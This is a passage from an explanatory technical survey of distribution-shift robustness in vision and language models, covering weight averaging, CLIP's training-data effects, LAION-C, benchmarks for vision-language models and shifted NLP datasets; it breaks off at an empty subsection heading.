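It is fairly clear why averaging the weights helps when only the last layer differs, because it is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The models make different mistakes. The zero-shot model is more confident on most of the shifted sets, and the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet, so each tends to have more influence on the combined prediction where it is more accurate.

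The same reasoning doesn't extend to whole networks, because averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starting points usually gives chance accuracy. A fine-tuned network apparently stays close enough to the original that every mixture of the two still works, but Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact reason open.

Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less important. Two learning rates gave models that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift, so ImageNet accuracy could not have been used to choose between them.

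Researchers have since used the method on language models for a different purpose. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages weights from early and late in fine-tuning to combine the early model's varied answers with the late model's higher accuracy on a single try.

### Data, language or loss function

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that its scores alone could not show what made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five candidates:

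- the number of training images
- the kind of training images
- learning from text instead of labels
- using captions to classify
- the contrastive loss

The experiments of Taori and Miller with smaller training sets had already made the first unlikely.

To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and real captions. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of its training photographs back to the site and collected their titles, descriptions and tags. One photograph with the ImageNet label "payphone", for example, had the title "A Phone Call at Night". The text included the class name for 94% of the photographs. They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the photographs and labels.

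The CLIP models followed roughly the same trend lines as ordinary ImageNet models, so learning from language did not add robustness on these images. However, the best CLIP model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the comparison is weak evidence about accurate models.

A second experiment instead removed the language from a captioned dataset, YFCC-15M, which has 15 million Flickr images. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on labels found by searching the captions for class names. A caption mentioning a church gave the label "church". This procedure used no text encoder, but it produced about the same accuracy and effective robustness as CLIP training on the same images.

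In further tests, the contrastive loss and the use of captions to classify had little or no effect. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Language helped indirectly, because web captions make it possible to train on hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody has labelled.

This finding narrows down the source of CLIP's robustness but doesn't identify it exactly, because "the training distribution" covers everything about the images, from the range of camera angles to the number of cartoons.

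### Whose test set counts as in-distribution

Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness against ImageNet accuracy, as almost everyone else did. Shi and colleagues found that this can make a model look robust only because it never trained on ImageNet.

Their solution is to use two reference sets at once, one from each kind of training data. Instead of a line, they fit a plane that predicts shifted accuracy from two ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

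$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b)$$

Suppose an ImageNet model scores 75% on ImageNet and 55% on YFCC, a CLIP model scores 55% on ImageNet and 75% on YFCC, and both score 58.7% on some shifted set. A line of slope 1 through the ImageNet model's scores predicts only 36.6% for a model with 55% on ImageNet, so the CLIP model seems to have 22 points of effective robustness. With YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet model would seem to have the same 22 points. A plane with $w_x = w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.3$ predicts 58.7% for both, so by this measure neither model has any effective robustness.

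When Shi and colleagues compared real models this way, the advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. This suggests that ImageNet accuracy understates how good CLIP is in general, so part of its apparent robustness is ordinary accuracy.

### Near-copies of the test images

A model trained on web images may have already seen the test images, which is the most obvious worry about it. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, but researchers can train similar models on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. It contains about 200 million images after deduplication.

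Mayilvahanan and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which some of them removed about 12 million images from a CLIP training set, choosing those most similar to images in ImageNet's validation set and five of its shifted versions. CLIP models trained on the remaining images still generalised well, so near-copies could not explain most of the robustness.

The experiment removed near-copies of the test images but did not address domain contamination, because deleting the near-copies of one sketch leaves thousands of other sketches in the training data. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics, compared with at least 7.9% before the deletion.

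### CLIP trained without renditions

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, the researchers therefore tried to remove the whole domain:

1. One of them sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand. An image counted as natural if it kept the fine texture of the real object, and as a rendition if the texture was flat or simplified. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, counted as ambiguous.
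2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images, starting from an existing CLIP model.
3. They set the thresholds so that 98% of the images a classifier accepted in a validation sample were correct, even though it then missed more than half of the suitable ones.
4. They ran the classifiers on all 200 million images, which gave 57 million natural images (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions.
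5. They used the same classifiers to remove misplaced images from the test sets.

Two more people later labelled 3,000 of the images again, and the majority verdict matched the original label for 93% of them.

The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The natural test sets in the table are ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the photographs in DomainNet. The rendition sets are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's five other styles. All the scores are averages over the cleaned versions.

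| Training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on natural images was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so it had not simply learned less about the objects.

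The many ambiguous images in the random sample are not the main explanation for the difference, because the training set in the second row had none and did just as well on renditions. They probably helped, though, since the random sample reached a similar score with only about 5 to 8 million clear renditions.

Removing the misplaced test images made the effect clearer. On the original test sets, the natural-only model scored 22.0% on renditions, because some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

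#### What contamination does not explain

On renditions, the natural-only model had much lower effective robustness than the other CLIP models, but on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, all the models had about the same. CLIP's advantage on unusual photographs therefore doesn't depend on having seen drawings. It may come from the variety of photographs on the web, or partly from using ImageNet as the reference set, the problem that Shi and colleagues identified.

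Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalisation. That fairly describes most of the gain on renditions, but it is too strong a claim about CLIP's robustness as a whole.

They also found that models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on rendition tests, but adding a small number of renditions still helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images. A fairly even mixture of the two gave the best overall accuracy. The paper's text gives the best share of renditions as between a quarter and a half, but a figure caption gives it as between a half and three quarters.

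#### How far the result reaches

All of these models used ViT-B/32, a fairly small image encoder, and trained on at most 57 million images, a seventh of what the original CLIP had. The loss might be smaller in a larger model. But at every training-set size from 4 million to 57 million images, the natural-only models scored around 0.4 times as high as the random-sample ones on most rendition sets.

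The experiment also covers only one kind of domain. The researchers expect the same result for others, but a classifier based on texture can't separate French storefronts from American ones, for example. Newer test sets such as LAION-C use images that are rare on the web in an attempt to avoid the problem.

### Whether other styles can replace a missing one

LAION-Natural contained no renditions of any kind. A model also trained on paintings and clip art might do better on sketches, even with no sketches in its training data.

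Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with much smaller training sets. They started with captioned natural images and added pictures in DomainNet's other styles, keeping the total number of images similar. They then tested every model on the same sketches, which showed only some of DomainNet's classes.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
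| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of DomainNet's remaining classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of DomainNet's remaining classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles alone closed a little over 40% of the gap between the model trained only on natural images and the one that had seen sketches of the tested classes. Adding sketches of unrelated objects raised this to 70%. This transfer between styles could explain why removing near-copies lowered performance so little in the 2023 study, since sketches of other things and many other styles remained in the training data.

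Oddly, sketches of DomainNet's remaining classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut. If all the training sketches show cats and chairs, for example, a model can learn that a sketch is always one or the other, and it will then label a sketch of a dog as a cat or a chair. Sketches of objects that aren't among the possible answers can't cause this mistake.

Kempf and colleagues also see a larger possible role for language than Fang and colleagues did. Ordinary classifiers became more robust too when trained on more varied styles, but CLIP models consistently did better under shift. Kempf and colleagues think the richer information in captions may be the reason.

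The benefit of training on varied styles depended heavily on how similar the styles were. Results for clip art were much like those for sketches, with accuracy of 27.4% when training included no clip art and 36.6% when it included clip art of the tested classes. But on quickdraw, a set of very crude line drawings, a model trained on all the styles got 50.7% of pictures right for classes it had seen in that style and 1.7% for classes it had seen only in other styles. Training with captions that never mentioned the style brought the model's final features for quickdraw pictures closer to those for other images, but accuracy on classes it had not seen as quickdraw pictures fell to 0.7%. In the network's earlier layers, quickdraw pictures still shared fewer features with the other styles than those styles shared with one another.

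## Test sets for models trained on images from the web

CLIP did well on sketches and cartoons partly because its training data already contained such images, a problem called domain contamination. The same problem affects tests that use altered photographs. The web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on it has probably seen many of the distortions in ImageNet-C, which were meant to be unfamiliar. Researchers have since built tests that use stranger distortions, questions about altered pictures, and easy questions asked in several slightly different ways.

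### Six distortions meant to be rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, distorted photographs from ImageNet's validation set in six ways that they expected to be rare even among billions of web images:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the image sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
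- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other shapes.
- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

LAION-C merges 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the test too. Each broad class has 273 photographs, and each photograph appears at five intensities of each of six distortions, which makes about 131,000 images. The paper reports results for 58 vision models, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that are now old.

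Nineteen students each judged 600 images in a darkened laboratory, giving 11,400 judgements in all. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons.

### Is LAION-C further from web images than ImageNet-C?

Li and colleagues give three arguments that it is. First, they searched LAION-400M, the public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. Judging by eye, they easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. This shows that such pictures exist in the training data, but not how common they are. The search also provides little evidence about the new distortions. Photo mosaics and glitch art are both established styles, and the code for Glitched was inspired by a public tool for making such images.

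The models did much better on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes than on LAION-C, and the researchers also take this as a sign that LAION-C is less familiar. But a test can be hard for other reasons. They had tuned the intensities so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would be reduced to guessing at the highest level, so the difficulty was partly built in. The same reasoning would also imply, oddly, that the Luminance Checkerboard distortion is familiar, since one model scored 98.6% on it.

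The best of the three arguments compares features. Li and colleagues ran the images through a CLIP encoder and calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is

$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two collections, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the features vary. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For averages of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the distance is 9 + 1 = 10. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

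How far test images are from typical web images depends on how strongly they are distorted and what they show. Unlike difficulty, this distance doesn't depend on whether a model gets the answers right. An extreme blur would probably be further from typical web images than a slight one, even for a model trained on plenty of both.

To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to be classified, the researchers fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. The model had already been trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet.

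| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best other model or the same one | Best person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 58.2% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 81.0% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% |

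The fourth column gives the best score without training on the distortions. The large gains from training on them suggest that the model had not already learned to handle most of them from web images. The same experiment on ImageNet-C would make the evidence much stronger, because it would show whether the model had less left to learn about the distortions in that test set.

The gains on Geometric Shapes and Stickers are uncertain because the paper's results conflict. It reports scores before fine-tuning of 64.4% on Geometric Shapes and 24.6% on Stickers, but its scores for the separate intensities average about 12% and 45%.

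### How models rank on LAION-C

Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed more on LAION-C. For example, two models with 88.3% and 87.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 57.8% and 42.3% on LAION-C. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

For nine models pretrained on LAION, the researchers report a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other shifted test sets. The 27-point figure probably includes differences between intensities as well as between models, because the four LAION-pretrained models with published averages scored between 36% and 57%, too narrow a range to produce it.

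LAION-C and ImageNet-C still rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66, which means that, if there are no ties, they put 83% of pairs of models in the same order. A model that does well on ImageNet-C therefore usually does well on LAION-C, though LAION-C can change the choice between two similar models. Differences in ordinary accuracy could explain much of the agreement, since the figure doesn't correct for them.

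Results seem to differ more between some individual distortions. BEiT-v2-L scored 43.8% on Stickers and 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, while the model in the fine-tuning experiment scored 24.6% and 64.4%. This reversal might come from an error in the results, because the conflicting scores for the second model are close to BEiT-v2-L's. If the reversal is real, it suggests that gains don't transfer between these two ways of hiding an object.

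### Comparison with people

The best model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best human scores on each distortion averaged 55.2%, and the average person scored 47.0%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%.

People were about as good as the best models on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, so the models' lead came from the other three distortions. At the highest intensity, the shapes and stickers covered more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used whatever background was still visible. Using the background is a useful ability, but it is different from recognising a partly hidden object.

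The models also made different mistakes from people. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which a model and a person are either both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If they actually agree on 68% of images, kappa is 0.33. The values for real models were at most about 0.45, similar to those of older models. Higher accuracy has apparently not made models see more like people.

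### Questions about altered pictures

Many current models answer questions about images instead of choosing a class. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 open-weight vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. They left the questions unchanged and altered the images in 49 ways, 42 of them at three severities and seven in a single version, for a total of 133 conditions.

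The questions came from two existing benchmarks. The researchers used 869 from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder questions on academic subjects. To find out how much the pictures mattered, they also asked the questions without the pictures. This lowered scores by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro across the nine models in the main comparison.

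How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the models lost. On MMBench, a severe change in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Some changes that shift or resample the pixels lowered it by up to 34 points. Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points and inverting its colours by 10.1, but these two figures may overstate the models' weakness because the alterations can change the right answer to a question about position or colour.

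Saxena and colleagues also calculated a mean corruption error, as in ImageNet-C, using the weakest model on each benchmark as the reference. The table shows some of the results, along with the share of the picture's benefit that alterations removed on average. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Corruption error, MMBench | Corruption error, MMMU-Pro | Benefit lost, MMBench | Benefit lost, MMMU-Pro |
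| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62.9 | 89.0 | 3.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 77.5 | 98.9 | 3.9% | −6.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 78.2 | 100.0 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 92.0 | 85.0 | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 101.1 | 6.4% | 24.2% |

Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest corruption error on MMBench, and InternVL3.5-14B had the lowest on MMMU-Pro, where it was also the most accurate model on unaltered pictures. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between corruption errors on the two benchmarks is only about 0.2.

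This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because corruption error depends heavily on how good a model is at the questions to begin with. Ranking the models by the share of the picture's benefit they lost raises the rank correlation to about 0.55. On MMMU-Pro, however, the pictures help so little that a few questions can change the result under this measure. Qwen3-VL-4B's negative score means it did slightly better with altered pictures than with the originals.

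### Misleading labels and generated scenes

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, looked at changes in what a picture shows instead of its quality. They tested 22 models with three kinds of images:

- pictures with misleading text, including 1,000 photographs of objects with a wrong name physically attached
- the unusual photographs of ImageNet-A
- generated pictures of animals in odd scenes, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day

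A search program repeatedly changed the prompts for the generated pictures to find ones that made a classifier fail. The prompts it selected caused errors more than 84% of the time, so low scores on these images show that such failures exist but do not measure how often they occur.

The models included CLIP, adversarially trained versions of CLIP, and SigLIP2, a newer Google model that also learns from captioned images. Jia and colleagues used them to classify images, outline objects and answer questions.

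SigLIP2 did best in nearly every classification test and had the best overall results on the other two tasks, so its advantage carried over between quite different kinds of images. The comparison can't show which of the differences in its data and training was responsible. The question-answering results are even harder to interpret, because the researchers connected different image encoders to different language models.

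The gains from adversarial training did not transfer to ImageNet-A or to the photographs with misleading labels. The adversarially trained versions of CLIP averaged 34.2% and 31.6% on them, both below ordinary CLIP. Adversarial training had also often made ResNet-50 worse on natural shifts.

The models' rankings varied with the kind of image, and a model that did well on one kind could still do poorly on others. When outlining objects, BLIP2, another vision-language model, was hardly affected by misleading text but did poorly on ImageNet-A and the generated pictures.

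### Designs and methods that lead on different test sets

Most comparisons of vision-language models mix up the effects of architecture and training data. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) avoided much of this by training several models on the same 12 million captioned images. The models' image encoders were similar in size and had all been pretrained on ImageNet. The CLIMP model replaces the transformers in CLIP with Mamba, a design that reads its input in sequence and keeps a running summary. RoPE-ViT was the strongest of the transformers trained the same way.

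| Test set | CLIMP with Mamba-2 | RoPE-ViT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 40.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 37.0% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6% | 47.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6% | 16.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 49.8% | 40.1% |

CLIMP's lead on ImageNetV2 is about the same as its lead on ImageNet, so extra robustness isn't needed to explain it. RoPE-ViT did slightly better than CLIMP on renditions and on the ImageNet-A photographs, despite its lower ImageNet accuracy.

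Shabtay and colleagues report that CLIMP had the best average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-Sketch. That result depends almost entirely on ImageNet-O; without it, this version of CLIMP and RoPE-ViT both average about 31.5%. ImageNet-O contains images of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, and is meant to test whether a classifier can detect such objects. Ordinary accuracy on it is therefore hard to interpret and a poor basis for calling one design more robust.

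Training methods show a much larger split. Test-time adaptation adjusts a model, or its predictions, using the unlabelled images it receives in use. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 such methods on one CLIP model. The table shows how five of them changed the model's average accuracy on four natural shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R) and on ImageNet-C.

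| Method | Change on natural shifts (points) | Change on corruptions (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPS | +5.8 | +1.9 |
| DoTA | +5.3 | +0.3 |
| R-TPT | +2.4 | −21.0 |
| BATCLIP | +0.3 | +5.4 |
| DeYO | +0.7 | +9.5 |

TPS, the best method on natural shifts, adjusts the representation of each class name, while DeYO, the best on corruptions, adjusts the layers that rescale the network's features. Huang and colleagues suggest that rescaling helps with noise and blur because these change the mean and spread of the features, whereas unusual photographs and paintings need a different correction. TPS also raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 3.6 points, so part of its gain under shift is a general improvement.

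### How much room the older test sets have left

ImageNet-R seems to have the least room for improvement and ObjectNet the most. CLIP with averaged weights had already reached about 89% accuracy on ImageNet-R, 80% on ImageNet-A and 71% on ObjectNet.

Smaller models are further from perfect accuracy. The CLIP model that Huang and colleagues used scored 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 47.9% on ImageNet-A, and the best adaptation method raised these scores to 79.3% and 58.4%.

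It is less clear how much the strongest recent encoders have improved on ObjectNet. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports 91.3% mean recall, not ordinary accuracy, for a retrained encoder. Another encoder reaches 96.7% mean recall on ImageNet, well above the 90.1% accuracy of the best ImageNet classifier that Li and colleagues list, so the ObjectNet figure doesn't show that the test is nearly solved.

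The leading general-purpose models still lose accuracy on newer visual tests. *AdaLoop* (2026) gives results on 24 tasks, such as completing jigsaws, counting points and imagining how a shape folds:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap on the logit scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% | 14.6 | 1.0 |
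| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% | 22.6 | 1.0 |

The gap in points nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but the gap on the logit scale hardly changes. GPT-6 Astra is better at these tasks in general, and its small gap in points is about what we would expect from its ID accuracy. None of the three models was trained on the benchmark before the test, so some of the drop may be because the OOD versions are harder.

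### Easy questions asked in four ways

A model can do well on average and still fail unpredictably when a question changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. About 58% of them include an image.

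The researchers asked 18 models every question six times. Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four tries each. If $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to version $j$ out of six, the score for a family is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}$$

with the division applied to each version separately. A model that always answers three versions correctly, and the fourth five times out of six, scores 5/15, or 33%. Its ordinary accuracy on that family is 96%.

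| Model | Accuracy on a single try | All 16 tries correct | The same, mathematics and procedures | The same, vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 93.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

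The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strict score. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. The variants were about as hard as the originals, so the strict score does not measure a generalisation gap.

Failing one version also only weakly predicted failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly four times in a row. If its failures were unrelated, it would have passed 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of the families, and it passed 80.5%. Most failures therefore come from something about a particular version rather than a missing skill, and the same version often causes many models to fail. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

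Like ImageNet-A, the exam contains only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so its scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. It is also harder for people than its name suggests. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and all four people who tried a question got it right in only 86 of the 136 families, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found hardest.

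Vision was the main weakness. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual errors, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and a second judge put the share at 72%. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on those involving mathematics and procedures.

Consistency on one kind of question did not guarantee consistency on another. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 10 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on mathematics and procedures but 14.5 points lower on vision, though these differences are uncertain because they are based on 40 and 51 families. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort also helped unevenly, adding 42.4 points to its strict score on mathematics and procedures but only 3.1 points on vision.

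## Whether language models that generalise to one shifted dataset generalise to others

A language model that does well on one shifted dataset may have learned the task, or the dataset may happen to suit it. To tell which, researchers need several shifted test sets for the same task and a way to remove the part of each score that in-distribution accuracy predicts. Boglioni and colleagues had both in their 2025 study of partial correlations, but earlier benchmarks are also useful.

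### Question answering

Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models on all of the shifted SQuAD test sets, so scores on different kinds of text can be compared. They found that the original SQuAD score explained 97% of the variation in scores on New York Times articles, 90% on Reddit posts and 89% on Amazon reviews, which is the same linear trend as in images. Fits this close mean that the Reddit and Amazon scores must have a correlation of at least 0.79, even if no model has robustness that carries over between the two.

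Some models did not follow the trend. XLNet had the highest score on SQuAD and on the new Wikipedia passages, but it lost nearly 10 points on the newspaper articles, where the average loss was 3.8. A variant called XLNet-123, which scored only 0.2 points lower on SQuAD, did not have this large a drop on the newspaper articles and beat XLNet by 4 points on Amazon. Delphi, a model trained on six question-answering datasets, was well above the trend on both Reddit and Amazon, although many other models with extra training data stayed close to it.

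*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to over 350 models and 15 shifted datasets. Architecture made no difference to robustness, and neither did two training methods designed to improve it. Most of the models that did better than the trend had seen few or no SQuAD examples. Some of these used in-context learning, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The best fine-tuned model beat the best of these by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the shifted datasets.

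Some of that advantage may come from using SQuAD as the reference, just as some of CLIP's may come from using ImageNet. The main comparison also averages results across the 15 shifted datasets, so it can't show whether a model that beats the trend on medical articles also beats it on film plots.

### GLUE-X and BOSS

GLUE-X adds between one and four shifted test sets to each of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The best model overall, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on the ordinary tests and 74.6 on the shifted ones, but Yang and colleagues found that it led on only four of the eight tasks. The three sizes of T5, another pretrained model, took the top three places on shifted versions of MRPC, a paraphrase task, but the smallest T5 came second to last on the shifted grammar test. MRPC was also the only task where models with higher scores on the ordinary test tended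 to do worse under shift.

The researchers fine-tuned each model separately for each task, though, so these reversals may only show that different pretrained models suit different tasks. BOSS is better for testing transfer because it has three shifted test sets for every task. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes, varied the amount of training, and plotted shifted scores against ID scores:

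| Task | ID dataset | Shifted datasets | Usual pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | Rising line |
| Toxic comments | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | Rising line, but falling on AdvCivil |
| Finding names in text | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | Rising line |
| Question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | Slow rise, then a fast one |
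| Language inference | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | Fall, then rise |

Yuan and colleagues think that question-answering models first learn shortcuts that work only on SQuAD, and learn the task itself later. They give a similar explanation for the fall and rise in language inference scores. But the scores on ANLI stay between about 28% and 38%, and guessing among three labels gives about 33%, so this pattern may not mean much.

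AdvCivil is a clearer exception. It consists of comments from Civil Comments that a program altered to fool a classifier. As models got better at classifying ordinary comments, they usually improved on the other shifted datasets too. But they got worse on AdvCivil, which a developer who tested only on ToxiGen would have missed.

Training methods also gave mixed results. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, was the best of five, raising scores on nine of the 15 shifted datasets. No method raised scores on all three shifted datasets in any task. FreeLB's largest gain, 6.1 points on AdvCivil, is doubtful because the ordinary model's score there is 57.5% in one of the paper's tables and 50.7% in another.

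#### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with larger, prompted ones. The table shows the results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model now long outdated, with examples from the ID dataset in its prompt. The shifted scores are averages over each task's three datasets.

| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | Fine-tuned, shifted | Prompted, ID | Prompted, shifted |
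| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
| Language inference | 89.4 | 45.5 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | 79.9 | 54.2 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

The prompted model did worse on every in-distribution dataset but better under shift on four of the five tasks. Its advantage did not extend to every dataset within a task. For example, it scored 32 points higher on SearchQA but 9 points lower on NewsQA. Overall, it scored higher on nine of the 15 shifted datasets.

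BOSS also favours the prompted model because Yuan and colleagues prioritised datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly. The filtering of ImageNet-A causes the same problem. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompted model may also have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

### Partial correlations in language inference

Boglioni and colleagues studied natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides how the second relates to the first. "Two dogs are running on a beach" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The dogs are asleep". It is neutral about "The dogs belong to a fisherman", which might or might not be true. The researchers removed the neutral examples, so guessing at random gives 50% accuracy.

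They used four sizes of OPT, from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three sizes of OLMo2, from 7 to 32 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 128, 64 or 32 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, repeating each setting three times, and tested it at several checkpoints during training. The other seven datasets were the shifted test sets.

The table shows the accuracy of the largest models after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over the three runs. For each run, the researchers used the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy.

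| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (ID) | Sentences based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten kinds of written and spoken English | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General examples | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Pairs that defeat simple shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
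| WNLI | Questions about what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases, and near-copies with another meaning | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT 30B looks as if it has learned language inference when tested on MNLI, but on PAWS it does no better than guessing.

#### How the calculation works

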